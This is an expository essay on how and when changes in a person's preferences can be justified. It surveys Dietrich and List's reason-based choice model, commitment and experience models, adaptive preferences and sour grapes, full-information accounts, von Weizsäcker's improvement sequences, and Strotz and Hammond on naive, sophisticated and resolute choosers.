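Even the demand for consistency may go further than a Humean can justify. John Broome argued this in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993) with the example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than climb mountains, because climbing frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between climbing and staying at home, he would rather climb, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences look circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone climbing is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, so he has preferences among four options, and they are not circular.

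The reply is a good one, but anyone with circular preferences could say something similar. To stop this, we would have to insist that some differences between options are too trivial to justify a preference, and that is a criticism of what people want. A Humean might answer that a difference matters whenever the person cares about it, but then no one would ever have to count as inconsistent. Broome concluded that Humeans must either require almost nothing of people's preferences or accept that some basic preferences are unreasonable. Even if he is right, this is far from a warrant rule. It would exclude a preference based on a trivial difference, but it wouldn't help us decide whether the banker had good reason to become a monk.

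### Preferences that depend on reasons

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, try to give reasons a place in decision theory. In their model a person does not respond to every feature of her options. The properties that move her at a given time make up her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. Her preferences follow from the two together:

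x is at least as good as y for her in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

*Preference Change* illustrates this with Paris, a student choosing a degree course. Medicine has a great professor but little mathematics, physics has a lot of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. Her weighing relation ranks having both properties first, then a great professor alone, then mathematics alone, then neither.

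| What moves Paris | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Professor and mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Professor only | Medicine first, physics and biology tied |
| Mathematics only | Physics first, medicine and biology tied |
| Neither | All three tied |

If Paris stops caring who teaches her, she will switch from medicine to physics. She need not have learned anything about either course, and her weighing relation stays the same.

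The model rules out some changes in preference. Dietrich and List show that it follows from two conditions, provided that the possible motivational states are suitably related. One is that a person is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. The other is that when a new property starts to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it does not change. For example, suppose that at first only mathematics motivates Paris, and she prefers physics to biology. Great professors then begin to matter to her too. If neither physics nor biology has any, she must still prefer physics.

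But the model doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Dietrich and List point out that properties can stop mattering to a person as well as start. A poor woman who becomes rich may stop caring how a policy affects the poor and start caring about luxuries, though she remembers everything she knew about poverty. In the model, her change is of the same kind as that of the businessman who turned to charity after a plane crash. Many people would say that he has come to see something important that she no longer sees.

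Dietrich and List recognize that justifying a preference takes more than explaining it. In one example, a policy maker supports invading a country because this would make oil cheap. The prospect of cheap oil explains his preference, but it is hard to find a theory of just war on which it justifies an invasion. They count a preference as justified if the properties that move the person are ones that ought to move her, and if she weighs them acceptably. A preference can therefore be unjustified because she gives the right properties the wrong weights, or because she considers properties that should not count at all.

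To apply this, we need to know which properties ought to count. An egoist would include only those that affect the person herself, while a utilitarian would include everybody's welfare. The model can represent either view without favouring one. If Paris's evidence for preferring physics is that it contains a lot of mathematics, she can check this in the prospectus, but she won't find out there whether mathematics is worth caring about.

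### A basic level that never moves

The model also has trouble with some changes that people go through. Suppose Paris's weighing relation ranks any set that includes a lot of mathematics below having no motivating properties. Then she can never prefer physics to medicine, whatever moves her. If only mathematics moves her, it counts against physics. If only the professor does, she prefers medicine, and if neither does, the courses tie. She could become a keen mathematician only if her weighing relation changed, but Dietrich and List treat that relation as fixed.

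They could reply that Paris might begin to be moved by a further property, such as the elegance of a proof, and that she ranks mathematics with elegance very highly. That would work, but they would then be adding properties as freely as Stigler and Becker added commodities. It also seems arbitrary to say that she can start to notice elegance but can't come to dislike mathematics less.

*Preference Change* also concludes that the model does not describe changes in basic preferences. The weighing relation is very like a preference relation, and Dietrich and List later accepted that name for it. Paris's ranking of courses would then depend on a more basic ranking of properties, which stays the same. Her case still differs from that of someone who wants a lottery ticket once she learns it has won. Bayes' rule does not govern what Paris finds moving, because that is not one of her beliefs, and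 we can still ask whether she had good reason to be moved.

The weighing relation need not be consistent either. One of Dietrich and List's examples concerns three cars: one fast and big, one fast and green, and one big and green. When speed and size motivate the buyer, she ranks the cars as if speed mattered more than size. When size and greenness motivate her, she ranks them as if size mattered more than greenness, and when speed and greenness do, as if greenness mattered more than speed. Each of her rankings is transitive, but the weighing relation behind them is cyclic. This can happen only because no car on sale has just one of the properties. If there were such cars, she would have to compare all three properties at once. So someone who checked only her preferences between actual cars might never discover the inconsistency.

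### Experiences that overcome a commitment

In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli propose a model in which the basic preferences themselves change. For example, Doyle and Paris are both studying medicine and prefer it to physics equally strongly. Both then see a patient die. They already knew that patients die and roughly how it would feel, so they learn nothing relevant. Yet Doyle now prefers physics and switches to it, while Paris does not.

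An experience in this model has two parts: the preferences it suggests, here physics over medicine, and an intensity. Each of a person's existing preferences has a commitment, a number for how hard it is to dislodge. The person considers every consistent ranking that includes the suggested preference and works out

cost of a ranking = sum of her commitments to the old preferences it abandons

If she changes, she adopts the ranking with the lowest cost. She changes if and only if

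intensity of the experience ≥ lowest cost

The patient's death has an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6 and Paris's is 8, so the death reverses his preference but not hers.

With more courses, what happens to one preference depends on the others. Suppose Doyle had ranked medicine first, biology second and physics third, and that his commitment was 6 to medicine over physics, 3 to medicine over biology and 1 to biology over physics.

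| New ranking | Commitments he gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, medicine, biology | 6 + 1 | 7 |
| Biology, physics, medicine | 6 + 3 | 9 |
| Physics, biology, medicine | 6 + 3 + 1 | 10 |

An experience of intensity 7 is just enough to move him to the ranking that puts physics first and medicine second. If his commitment to biology over physics had been 2, any change would have required overriding commitments totalling at least 8, and he would have stayed in medicine. The commitments also break the tie between the top two rankings in the table, which reverse the same number of pairs.

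Commitment to a preference depends on how robust the preference is, which need not match how strong it is. A fickle lover wants one person intensely and has changed his mind two days later, so his preference is strong but not robust. Most people prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but they would do very little to get the extra $10. Reversing that weak preference would still take something like conversion to a religion of poverty.

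Dietrich (2012), in *Modelling change in individual characteristics*, makes a related point about altruism. A bad experience might turn a very altruistic person into a selfish one. If a good experience had first confirmed her altruism, without making her any more altruistic, the same bad experience might have had less effect. So we can't predict how she will change from her present level of altruism alone. In Dietrich's simplest model a person has a level s, held with strength x, and an experience pulls her towards a level t with strength y:

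new level = (x × s + y × t) / (x + y), held with strength x + y

Suppose her altruism is 8 with strength 3. A bad experience that pulls her towards 2 with strength 1 lowers it to 6.5. If a good experience had first added 2 to the strength, the bad one would have lowered it only to 7. She would also have ended at 7 if the experiences had come in the other order.

Experiences add up in Dietrich's model. In Strohmaier and Messerli's model, a single experience of intensity 7 moves Doyle from medicine to physics, but ten experiences of intensity 3 would leave him in medicine unless they also weakened his commitment. That is odd if intensity is supposed to justify the change, because ten bad months on the wards seem a better reason to leave medicine than one terrible afternoon.

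Strohmaier and Messerli intend their inequality partly as a norm. They argue that if a paper cut suffered while reading philosophy could make a student reconsider her degree, she would never finish one. They also appeal to long plans and personal identity, as Grüne-Yanoff does in defending conservatism. These are good reasons to ignore small experiences, but they don't show that large ones justify new preferences. Suppose a car crash on the way to a lecture leaves a student preferring physics to medicine. The crash may be far more intense than the patient's death, but it is no more relevant to the choice of degree than the paper cut was. The model can't test whether an experience is relevant, because it takes the preference an experience suggests as an input.

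So intensity seems to be one of the causes of preference change. A psychologist might measure it, perhaps by how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was, since Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that very good and very bad experiences are both intense. The measure would have to be independent of the change it is meant to explain, which they admit would be difficult. With such a measure, she could check whether Doyle's experience was strong enough to change him, but not whether he was right to change. Similarly, almost no experience will change a fanatic whose commitment is 100, and nothing in the model makes that level of commitment unreasonable. Dietrich was more cautious about his own conditions, noting that rationality alone doesn't determine how someone's feelings, or her taste for wine, should change with experience.

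### Learning what matters

Elijah Millgram argued in *Practical Induction* (1997) that experience can teach us what is worth wanting, much as it teaches us what the world is like. We form general beliefs from particular observations, and he thought we should form general views about what matters from particular experiences of finding things good or bad. He treated pleasure and displeasure as the observations, and took pleasure to be a sign that something is worth having, not the goal itself.

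Suppose a woman moves to a small town because the rent is low. She is surprised by how much she likes it when shopkeepers greet her by name. Later she notices the same pleasure in a choir and in a small office, and misses it in a large one. She concludes that being known by the people around her matters, although nothing she wanted at the start gave her a reason to look for it. The next time she moves, she pays more rent to get it.

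Millgram thought we need this kind of reasoning because we keep ending up in situations our existing desires were not made for. Someone who could only work out how to get what she already wanted would cope badly with a new country or a new stage of life. This is a good reason to want to be able to learn new ends, but it doesn't show that pleasure is a reliable guide to them. A Humean can also reply that the woman, like Clara at the opera, has only learned what she enjoys, which changes a derived preference.

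Millgram would answer that she now wants to be known, and need not want it for the sake of the pleasure. If so, the pleasure must be a sign of something else, and it is hard to say what without assuming that some things are worth wanting whether or not we want them. People who accept that assumption can treat her pleasure as evidence and test it. She can see whether it lasts after the novelty fades, and her friends can tell her if she complains about the choir every Tuesday. These tests will catch many errors, but she would also pass them if a hypnotist had made her love being greeted.

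Another of Millgram's arguments suggests that the history of a desire matters to the person who has it. In an example from his 1998 paper, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a car salesman makes himself want the useless extras he has to sell. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them. He remembers how he came to want them and does not act on the desire. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire, because a genuine desire commits a person to some view of what supports it.

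That may be true of the salesman, but it can't be true of every desire that someone acquires on purpose. A woman who taught herself to enjoy swimming for her health can remember why she did it and still look forward to swimming. Perhaps the difference is that she has found something to enjoy in swimming, whereas he never found anything to enjoy in the extras.

### Working towards a value one does not yet have

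The woman in the small town came across her new value by accident, but Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to acquire one. For example, a student who finds classical music dull takes a music appreciation course because she wants to come to love it. She would not need the course if she already valued the music fully, but it is hard to understand why she keeps listening if she sees no value in it at all.

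This looks like a dilemma for anyone who thinks people can have reasons for new basic preferences. Either the new preference follows from what the student already wants and so isn't basic, or it doesn't and she seems to have no reason to acquire it. Callard answers that there is a stage in between, when the student dimly senses the music's value and knows that her sense of it is poor. She acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason that she expects to replace with a better one once she can appreciate the music properly.

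The student may also be motivated by something she already wants, such as impressing her friends. But that isn't her whole reason, because she would think she had failed if she stopped once they were impressed. Callard contrasts aspiration, in which the student is trying to learn what she should want from the music, with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value she thinks she already understands, such as a grade.

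The student's improving grasp plays the part of evidence here. After some weeks she hears a theme return in a different key and finds the moment exciting, and her earlier idea of the piece now strikes her as crude. Her teacher can check some of this, because whether the theme returned is a matter of fact. For the rest, Callard gives authority to the person the student is trying to become, who will understand the value better than she does now.

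That authority is the weak point, because a recruit to a cult can also begin with a dim sense that there is something in the teaching. He works at it, comes to find his old life shallow, and has teachers who confirm his progress. His later self will be as sure as the music lover that he now sees more clearly. Unlike the recruit, a music student can usually drop the course and hear what critics of Mozart think. But such differences concern how each of them learned, and we would have to judge separately whether what they learned to value was worth valuing. Callard describes well how somebody can act for reasons throughout a change in basic preferences, but it doesn't follow that the person was right to change.

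### What would one want if one knew everything?

Hume thought we could criticise a desire that depends on a false belief. Ignorance can mislead a person as badly as error, so it seems natural to ask what she would want if she were neither mistaken nor ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Richard Arneson's 1989 version of this idea, on which the preferences that count are those she would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without mistakes in reasoning. On this view, a change in her preferences would be warranted if it brought them closer to those.

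Richard Brandt proposed a test of this kind in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. For example, a woman who has disliked dogs since one bit her as a child may have known for years that most dogs are friendly. If she keeps reminding herself of this whenever she meets one, her dislike may fade. Bayes' rule doesn't cover such a change, because she already believed what she reminds herself of and so learns nothing new.

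Brandt's test concerns what the facts would cause a person to want. He accepted that some desires might survive only because a person had acquired them so early and so firmly, and he was prepared to count these as rational. Two people could then go through the same treatment and keep opposite desires, both rational by his standard. Hume's followers should be fairly comfortable with this, since Brandt doesn't claim that anything is worth wanting in itself.

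In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want, rather than what she would want for herself if fully informed. The two can differ, since a person who knew everything would have no use for a map, but a lost walker should still want one. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. The case is convincing but easy, because Lonnie presumably wants milk because he thinks it will make him feel better, so his mistake concerns a derived preference. The account is harder to apply to someone choosing between two ways of life that she would value for their own sake.

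David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same facts can be presented in different ways. Someone deciding whether to go on eating meat could study a table of figures, read a physiologist's description, or watch a film from inside a slaughterhouse. All three might be accurate and yet leave her with different desires. Asking for the most vivid presentation does not help, because there are many vivid ways to film a slaughterhouse. If her desires depend on the presentation, there may be no single answer to what she would want if she knew the facts.

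David Sobel raised a different problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. If she tried them one after the other, the first would affect how she experienced the second. Sobel's example is an Amish woman who does not know what other ways of living are open to her. Nobody can find out what her life is like while remembering a career in the city. The person might instead forget each life before beginning the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then have many conflicting memories, each shaped by the values she held at the time, and there is no reason to expect her to rank the lives sensibly.

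Connie Rosati asked in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) why anyone should defer to a fully informed version of herself. How well a person can appreciate a fact depends partly on her character, so to fully appreciate every fact about every life, she might have to become a very different person. A shy woman's fully informed self might be bold and find quiet evenings pointless, and the shy woman could reasonably reply that this was somebody else's taste. Railton's version is less vulnerable to this objection, because the informed self must consider what to want for the shy woman as she is. But the informed self would still judge from a point of view that the shy woman might not trust.

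On these accounts, the evidence for a new preference is how an idealised person would react, which nobody can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia says, more mildly, that there is no easy way to work out a person's ideal preferences from her actual ones and her circumstances. But we can run smaller tests. If a man enjoys foie gras, his friends can show him how farmers produce it and see whether he still wants it a month later. Velleman's point applies here too, because they must choose between showing him a film and giving him figures, but they can try both. If he still wants it after each, they have learned something about how well his taste withstands those facts.

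Such tests can expose preferences that depend on not knowing or not thinking about something. They are less useful when a person knows the facts and likes them. A bully who vividly understands how much his victims suffer might enjoy hurting them more, and his desire to hurt them would then pass Brandt's test.

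## When does the origin of a preference count against it?

Desires like the bully's can survive full knowledge of the facts. Some philosophers therefore ask which changes in preference we ought to distrust because of how they came about, instead of trying to describe how preferences should change. A change caused by hypnosis is an obvious example, but the best-known is that of the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them.

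The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If a farmer fences off the vine, the fox loses nothing by this standard, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion does little to justify the fence. Elster called such preferences adaptive. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he meant an unconscious reaction to cognitive dissonance, which here is the discomfort of wanting what one can't get.

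The fox in the fable has acquired a false belief, so even Hume could criticise him. A harder case is a fox who knows the grapes are sweet but no longer cares for sweet things.

The fox could also have stopped wanting grapes in other ways. If he had tasted a fallen grape and found it sour, he would have learned something. If he had admitted that the grapes were sweet and trained himself to enjoy blackberries instead, that would have been what Elster called character planning, which he thought harmless or even good for a person's autonomy. If the farmer had hypnotised the fox, that would have been manipulation, because the farmer would have chosen the change and bypassed the fox's judgement. The fox could end up with the same ranking of fruit each time, so an assimilation rule can't distinguish these cases. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* finds that the theories of preference change then available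 did not give a clear account of adaptive preferences.

Elster had trouble separating adaptation from character planning, since both start from a belief that something is out of reach. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, considers several distinctions he suggested. Elster called adaptation "purely causal", but character planning has causes too. He also said that adaptation happens behind a person's back, but so does getting hungry, and we don't think hunger threatens our autonomy.

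### Who has to approve?

We could instead ask the person whose preferences change. There are several ways to do this. A change might be acceptable if

- she would have approved of it beforehand, had she understood it;
- she approves of it afterwards;
- she approves of it at both times;
- the new preference is one she prefers to have (a higher-order preference);
- she would accept the way she acquired the new preference if she knew how it worked.

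Ines despised poetry at ten and would have refused anything designed to make her like it. Her school made her read it anyway, and at twenty she loves it. Tom joined a cult that kept him short of sleep and away from his friends. His present devotion would once have horrified him, but now he is grateful for it. Karim smokes, never wanted to depend on cigarettes, and wishes he didn't want them. Hanna was a keen runner until she lost the use of her legs. Five years later she cares more about her choir than she ever did about running.

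| Test | Ines (education) | Tom (indoctrination) | Karim (addiction) | Hanna (disability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on the question |
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Approval at both times | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on the question |
| Higher-order preference | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Accepts the process once she or he knows it | Passes | Unclear | Fails | Probably passes |

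If people's earlier selves had a veto over changes to their preferences, Ines's school should have left hers alone. A child who could refuse every such change might reach forty with the tastes of a ten-year-old. People's present wants nearly always give them reason to keep those wants, so a veto would block a great deal of growth. It would allow some, because a student who takes a music course in order to love music approves of the change in advance. But much of growing up happens without such approval, and a newborn has no earlier self who could give it.

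Hanna's result depends on what we ask her earlier self. At twenty-five she would probably have refused to stop caring about running. But if we had asked whether she would want to spend forty years longing to run after losing the use of her legs, she might have said no to that too. The second question is fairer, because the accident had already taken running away from her.

Requiring approval only afterwards avoids the veto, but it lets successful indoctrination pass. A competent cult teaches Tom to approve of its methods as well as its doctrines, so the more thoroughly it indoctrinates him, the more likely his new preferences are to pass the test. Requiring approval both before and after rules out Tom's change, but it also rules out Ines's again.

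Higher-order preferences seem to help in some cases but not others. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's wants and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. This explains well what is wrong with Karim's craving. But Colburn discusses a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman, about a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. If her higher-order preference decides the matter, she should suppress her reluctance, though the reluctance seems more her own than the wish to be rid of it. That wish could be adaptive, if she formed it because her society offers independent women so little.

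Tom's case has the same problem, since he now wants to be devoted. Higher-order preferences help mainly when the process that changed a person's wants did not also change their higher-order preferences. Nicotine, for example, changed what Karim wanted but not his higher-order preferences.

We also need to decide who has to accept the process. If it is Tom after his conversion, he may say that God used his tiredness to reach him. If it is Tom before he joined, his earlier self has a veto again. John Christman proposed in 1991 asking whether the person resisted the process, or would have resisted had she attended to it, provided that nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. Tom was exhausted, so under this test his lack of resistance doesn't count as acceptance. But Ines complained about her poetry lessons for years, so the test seems to count against her preference.

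### Influences that have to stay hidden

Colburn proposes a test that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. An influence on someone's preferences is covert if it would no longer explain them once she knew about it, and Colburn argues that covert influence undermines her autonomy.

His example, borrowed from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and probably think it is because ice cream is nice. If they find out about the frames, they may still want ice cream, but the explanation will change. They will either have found reasons of their own or have a craving they would rather not have.

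The fox, likewise, can't go on thinking the grapes are sour while recognising that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. A fox who trains himself to like blackberries knows what he is doing and why, so his new taste passes the test. Ines's taste for the poems passes too, because a teacher can tell her openly, "I'm giving you these poems because I think you will come to like them."

The test also sensibly distinguishes two versions of Hanna's case. If she tells herself that running was never much fun, and believes it only because she can't run, she resembles the fox. But she may instead say that running was wonderful and that she has since found other things to love, even though she knows that the accident made her look for them. She could rank the choir above running in either case.

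A test that looks only for hidden influences can miss addiction. Karim knows that nicotine causes his craving, so the influence isn't hidden. Colburn can still fault the craving because he also requires that a person would, on reflection, judge what she pursues to be valuable. A smoker who thinks smoking is one of the good things in life would meet both conditions.

Indoctrination can also be open. Imagine a cult that tells recruits it keeps them short of sleep because tired people are easier to convert. The recruits agree because they think tiredness brings them closer to God. I would still distrust their conversions. Colburn can accept this, since he claims only that covert influence is enough to undermine a person's independence. He leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough to secure independence.

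A preference with a bad origin may still be a good one, just as a belief based on tea leaves may be true. Someone who learns about the frames may think it over and buy an ice cream anyway. But she has lost one reason to trust her preference. She can no longer assume that she wants ice cream because of something she knows or likes about it, so she should think again.

### By which tastes should we judge a policy?

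Economists face a similar problem when a policy, like the tram, changes what people want. Elster (1986) pointed out that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, takes those preferences as given. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares an economist who drops this assumption to someone measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

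Suppose one town allows cars in its centre and a similar town bans them. People in each town prefer what they have, but would come to prefer the other arrangement if they lived with it for a few years. Neither town should change if we judge by the tastes people have now, but both should if we judge by the tastes they would have afterwards. Once both had changed and people's tastes had adapted, judging by later tastes would imply that both should change back.

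The opposite pattern is just as awkward. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. An objective standard of what is good for her might settle the matter, unless marriage and single life are equally good by that standard. If they are, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out that a theorist who lets preferences break the tie still has to decide which preferences to use.

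### When improvements cannot run in a circle

Von Weizsäcker looks for a series of smaller steps from one situation to another. In an improvement sequence, a person prefers each new situation to the one before it, judging by the tastes she has when she takes that step. If such a sequence leads from A to B and none leads back, B is in a sense better, even if she would refuse to move from A to B directly.

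Suppose the town centre has ten streets. A resident who is used to having j of them closed to cars gives the following value to having k closed:

U(k, when used to j) = k − 0.2 × (k − j)²

She likes closed streets but dislikes change, and large changes much more than small ones.

| Streets closed now | Proposal | Value of staying put | Value of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close all 10 | 0 | −10 |
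| 10 | Reopen all 10 | 10 | −20 |
| 0 | Close 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Close 2 more | 2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | Reopen 2 | 10 | 7.2 |

She would refuse to close all ten streets if none were closed, and would refuse to reopen all ten if they were closed. But if the council closes two at a time and lets her get used to each change, she will welcome every step until all ten are closed. She would then refuse to reopen even one, so no series of steps she welcomes leads back to open streets.

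She would also prefer each step by the tastes she has after it, so each step passes the test Cohen and Axelrod used, of looking better by both the old utility and the new. The whole change fails the test because she would have refused it beforehand. Whether a change passes therefore depends on how finely we divide it.

If a series of improvements could lead back to where it started, improvement would be useless as a guide, because every situation in the series would be better than itself. Von Weizsäcker shows that this can't happen if preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions. He uses "adaptive" more broadly than Elster does. Preferences are adaptive if, whenever a person who is used to x prefers y to x, she still prefers y to x once she is used to y, so she doesn't regret a change she wanted. Fixed preferences satisfy this trivially.

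The proof is easy if we can compare her utility before and after her tastes change, and if each situation is worth most to someone who is used to it. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be successive situations:

U(x₀, used to x₀) < U(x₁, used to x₀) ≤ U(x₁, used to x₁) < U(x₂, used to x₁) ≤ …

Each step makes her better off by her current tastes, and getting used to the result can only add to the gain. Her utility keeps rising, so she can't return to where she started.

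But many economists doubt that we can compare utilities across different tastes. Von Weizsäcker therefore also proves the result from rankings alone, in a model where situations are baskets of goods and tastes adapt fully after one period. He assumes that a slight change in the baskets or in a person's tastes never reverses a strict preference, and that she prefers more of everything. He also restricts her indifference curves, which join baskets that she likes equally. With two goods, if two different tastes give her curves through the same basket, the curves must either coincide or meet only there. With more goods, some mixture of the first and last baskets must also be able to replace the middle basket in any two-step improvement.

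He writes in his abstract that welfare economics is possible "if and only if" preferences are adaptive, but his own example shows that adaptiveness isn't enough without the other conditions:

| Used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Someone with these tastes moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. She wants each change beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, even though the three changes together leave her where she started.

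A simpler cycle arises when people tire of whatever they have. Bykvist's character could marry and divorce forever, improving her situation each time. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls such tastes anti-adaptive.

He also proves a converse. Suppose that no improvement sequence leads back to where it started, and that with a constant budget a person's purchases eventually settle at the same point whatever her initial tastes. Then her preferences are adaptive, and a fixed ranking V places y above x exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. For the resident, V is the number of closed streets. V looks like the utility function of someone whose tastes never change, so economists could use it in much the same way.

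The theorem improves on the bare two-option case, but it needs intermediate steps, so it doesn't cover choices like marriage that can't be made gradually. It is also doubtful that being higher in V always means being better. To connect the two, von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose an improvement sequence over staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for someone learning to play the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. A drinker may want slightly more each month than the month before, and never regret an increase once he is used to it. V would then rank a bottle a day above a glass. A cult could lead Tom to devotion in the same way, by asking for slightly more each week.

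Vanberg also worries that the ranking could justify coercion. If ten closed streets are truly better than none, a council might close them all tomorrow against everyone's wishes, as a parent forces a child to practise the piano. Von Weizsäcker writes approvingly of entrepreneurs who introduce things that most people would have voted against but later come to like. He also says, however, that in a free society a choice is legitimate simply because it is the person's own. Vanberg replies that if this is what matters, we should let people choose, and we don't need to know which option is truly better. I think that is right about a consumer buying her own lunch, but it helps the council less, because the council has to choose one arrangement for the whole town.

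### Is it disrespectful to call a preference adaptive?

Much of the debate about adaptive preferences concerns poor women in developing countries. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, describes the view that women may adapt to deprivation and oppression by coming to prefer things that are bad for them. For example, a mother who never went to school may not want her daughters to go. If so, a government that aimed only to satisfy people's preferences would do nothing for the daughters.

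Critics object that calling her preference adaptive treats her as someone who can't speak for herself, and that outsiders mostly say this about people few listen to anyway. Outsiders can also be wrong, because what looks like an adaptive preference may be a different idea of a good life or a sensible response to bad conditions, as Khader discusses in *Adaptive Preferences*. A woman who wants more food may eat last because her husband would otherwise hit her. She is choosing as well as she can, and her basic preferences need not have adapted.

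Elizabeth Barnes made a related point in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). If we dismiss Hanna's view of her own life because she has adapted to it, we have probably assumed from the start that her life must be worse. Most people have got used to their bodies, and we don't usually discount their views of their own lives for that reason.

Khader keeps the concept but wants theorists to take the risk of such mistakes seriously, look at the barriers people face, remember how hard it is to judge across cultures, and assume that people generally want to flourish. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader recommends that public institutions intervene, but in ways that respect women's agency and culture and serve their own deeply held desire to flourish.

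Colburn's account suggests another reply. When he calls a preference adaptive, he is making a claim about what explains it, and that claim can be true of anyone. He thinks covert influence is endemic in advertising, so it affects rich shoppers as well as poor villagers. This makes the label less insulting, though a person may still resent a stranger telling her that she doesn't know why she wants what she wants.

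Martha Nussbaum proposes a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, and admits that many women have not wanted some of them. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* she answers the charge of paternalism partly by making capability the political goal, so that people have each option but may decline it. For the fox, this would mean putting up a ladder and letting him decide whether to eat the grapes. If he climbs it and eats, his contempt for grapes was probably an adaptation. If he doesn't, we learn less, because a taste that faded over years may be slow to return. But somebody still has to decide which options to provide. A government that pays for schools but not casinos is judging what is worth wanting, and it can't derive that judgment from the history of anyone's preferences.

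## How should one choose when one's preferences will change?

Hanna did not choose the accident that ended her running, but people often know before making a choice that it will change what they want. A couple deciding whether to have a child usually expect to care about different things once they have one. They can take this expected change as given and ask how it should affect their decision. Economists have worked on that problem since the 1950s, mostly without asking whether the change would be good.

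### Plans that people will not keep

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined someone who values later pleasures less than present ones and decides today how to spread her spending over the coming years. He found that she usually would not keep to her plan, even if everything turned out as she expected.

Suppose a woman has $190 to spend over three years. She gives this year a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.4. She divides her money in proportion, so she plans to spend $100, $50 and $40. A year later she has $90 left. The second year now has a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 0.5, so she wants to spend $60 and leave only $30. She has learned nothing new, and her rule for weighting the years is the same. Strotz proved that such a person can rely on keeping her plans only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, as with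 weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each year then counts twice as much as the next, whenever she compares them.

Strotz used the word "spendthrifts" for people who never notice the problem. Someone who does notice it can precommit, which means making it impossible to change her plan later or setting a penalty for changing it. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this cost him interest. He thought people would precommit more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Someone who can't precommit can choose the best of the plans she will actually follow.

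In 1976 Peter Hammond extended the analysis to preferences that change in any way at all. His best-known example is a potential addict, who would most like to try a drug briefly and would rather never use it than become addicted. But he knows that once he has tried it, he will prefer to go on. The numbers here are invented:

| | Value to him before using | Value to him after using |
|---|---|---|
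| Use briefly, then stop | 10 | 5 |
| Never use | 6 | 0 |
| Use and go on using | 0 | 10 |

What happens depends on how he deals with his later self:

| Chooser | What he does | Result, by his first preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts, meaning to stop, and goes on | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Never starts | 6 |
| Sophisticated, and able to bind himself at a cost of 3 | Starts, and has to stop | 7 |
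| Resolute | Starts, and stops as planned | 10 |

### Is foresight enough?

The naive chooser picks the plan he likes best without asking whether he will follow it, and ends up with the result he most wanted to avoid. The sophisticated chooser works backwards from what he predicts he will do. He sees that if he started using he would go on, so his real options are addiction and abstinence, and he abstains. This takes an accurate forecast but no willpower. If he can check himself into a locked clinic in advance, he has a third option, which he should take as long as doing so reduces his payoff by less than 4.

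But sophistication can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose a woman has a bottle of wine that is worth 4 if she opens it this year, 7 next year, 12 in the third year and 20 in the fourth. She always counts a present pleasure in full and any later pleasure at half. If she is naive, she waits for the first two years because half of 20 is 10, which is more than 4 or 7, then opens the bottle in the third year because 12 is more than 10. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would open it in the third year. In the second year, waiting would therefore be worth only 6, so she would open it then for 7. In the first year, waiting is then worth only 3.5, so she opens it immediately and gets 4, the lowest of the four values.

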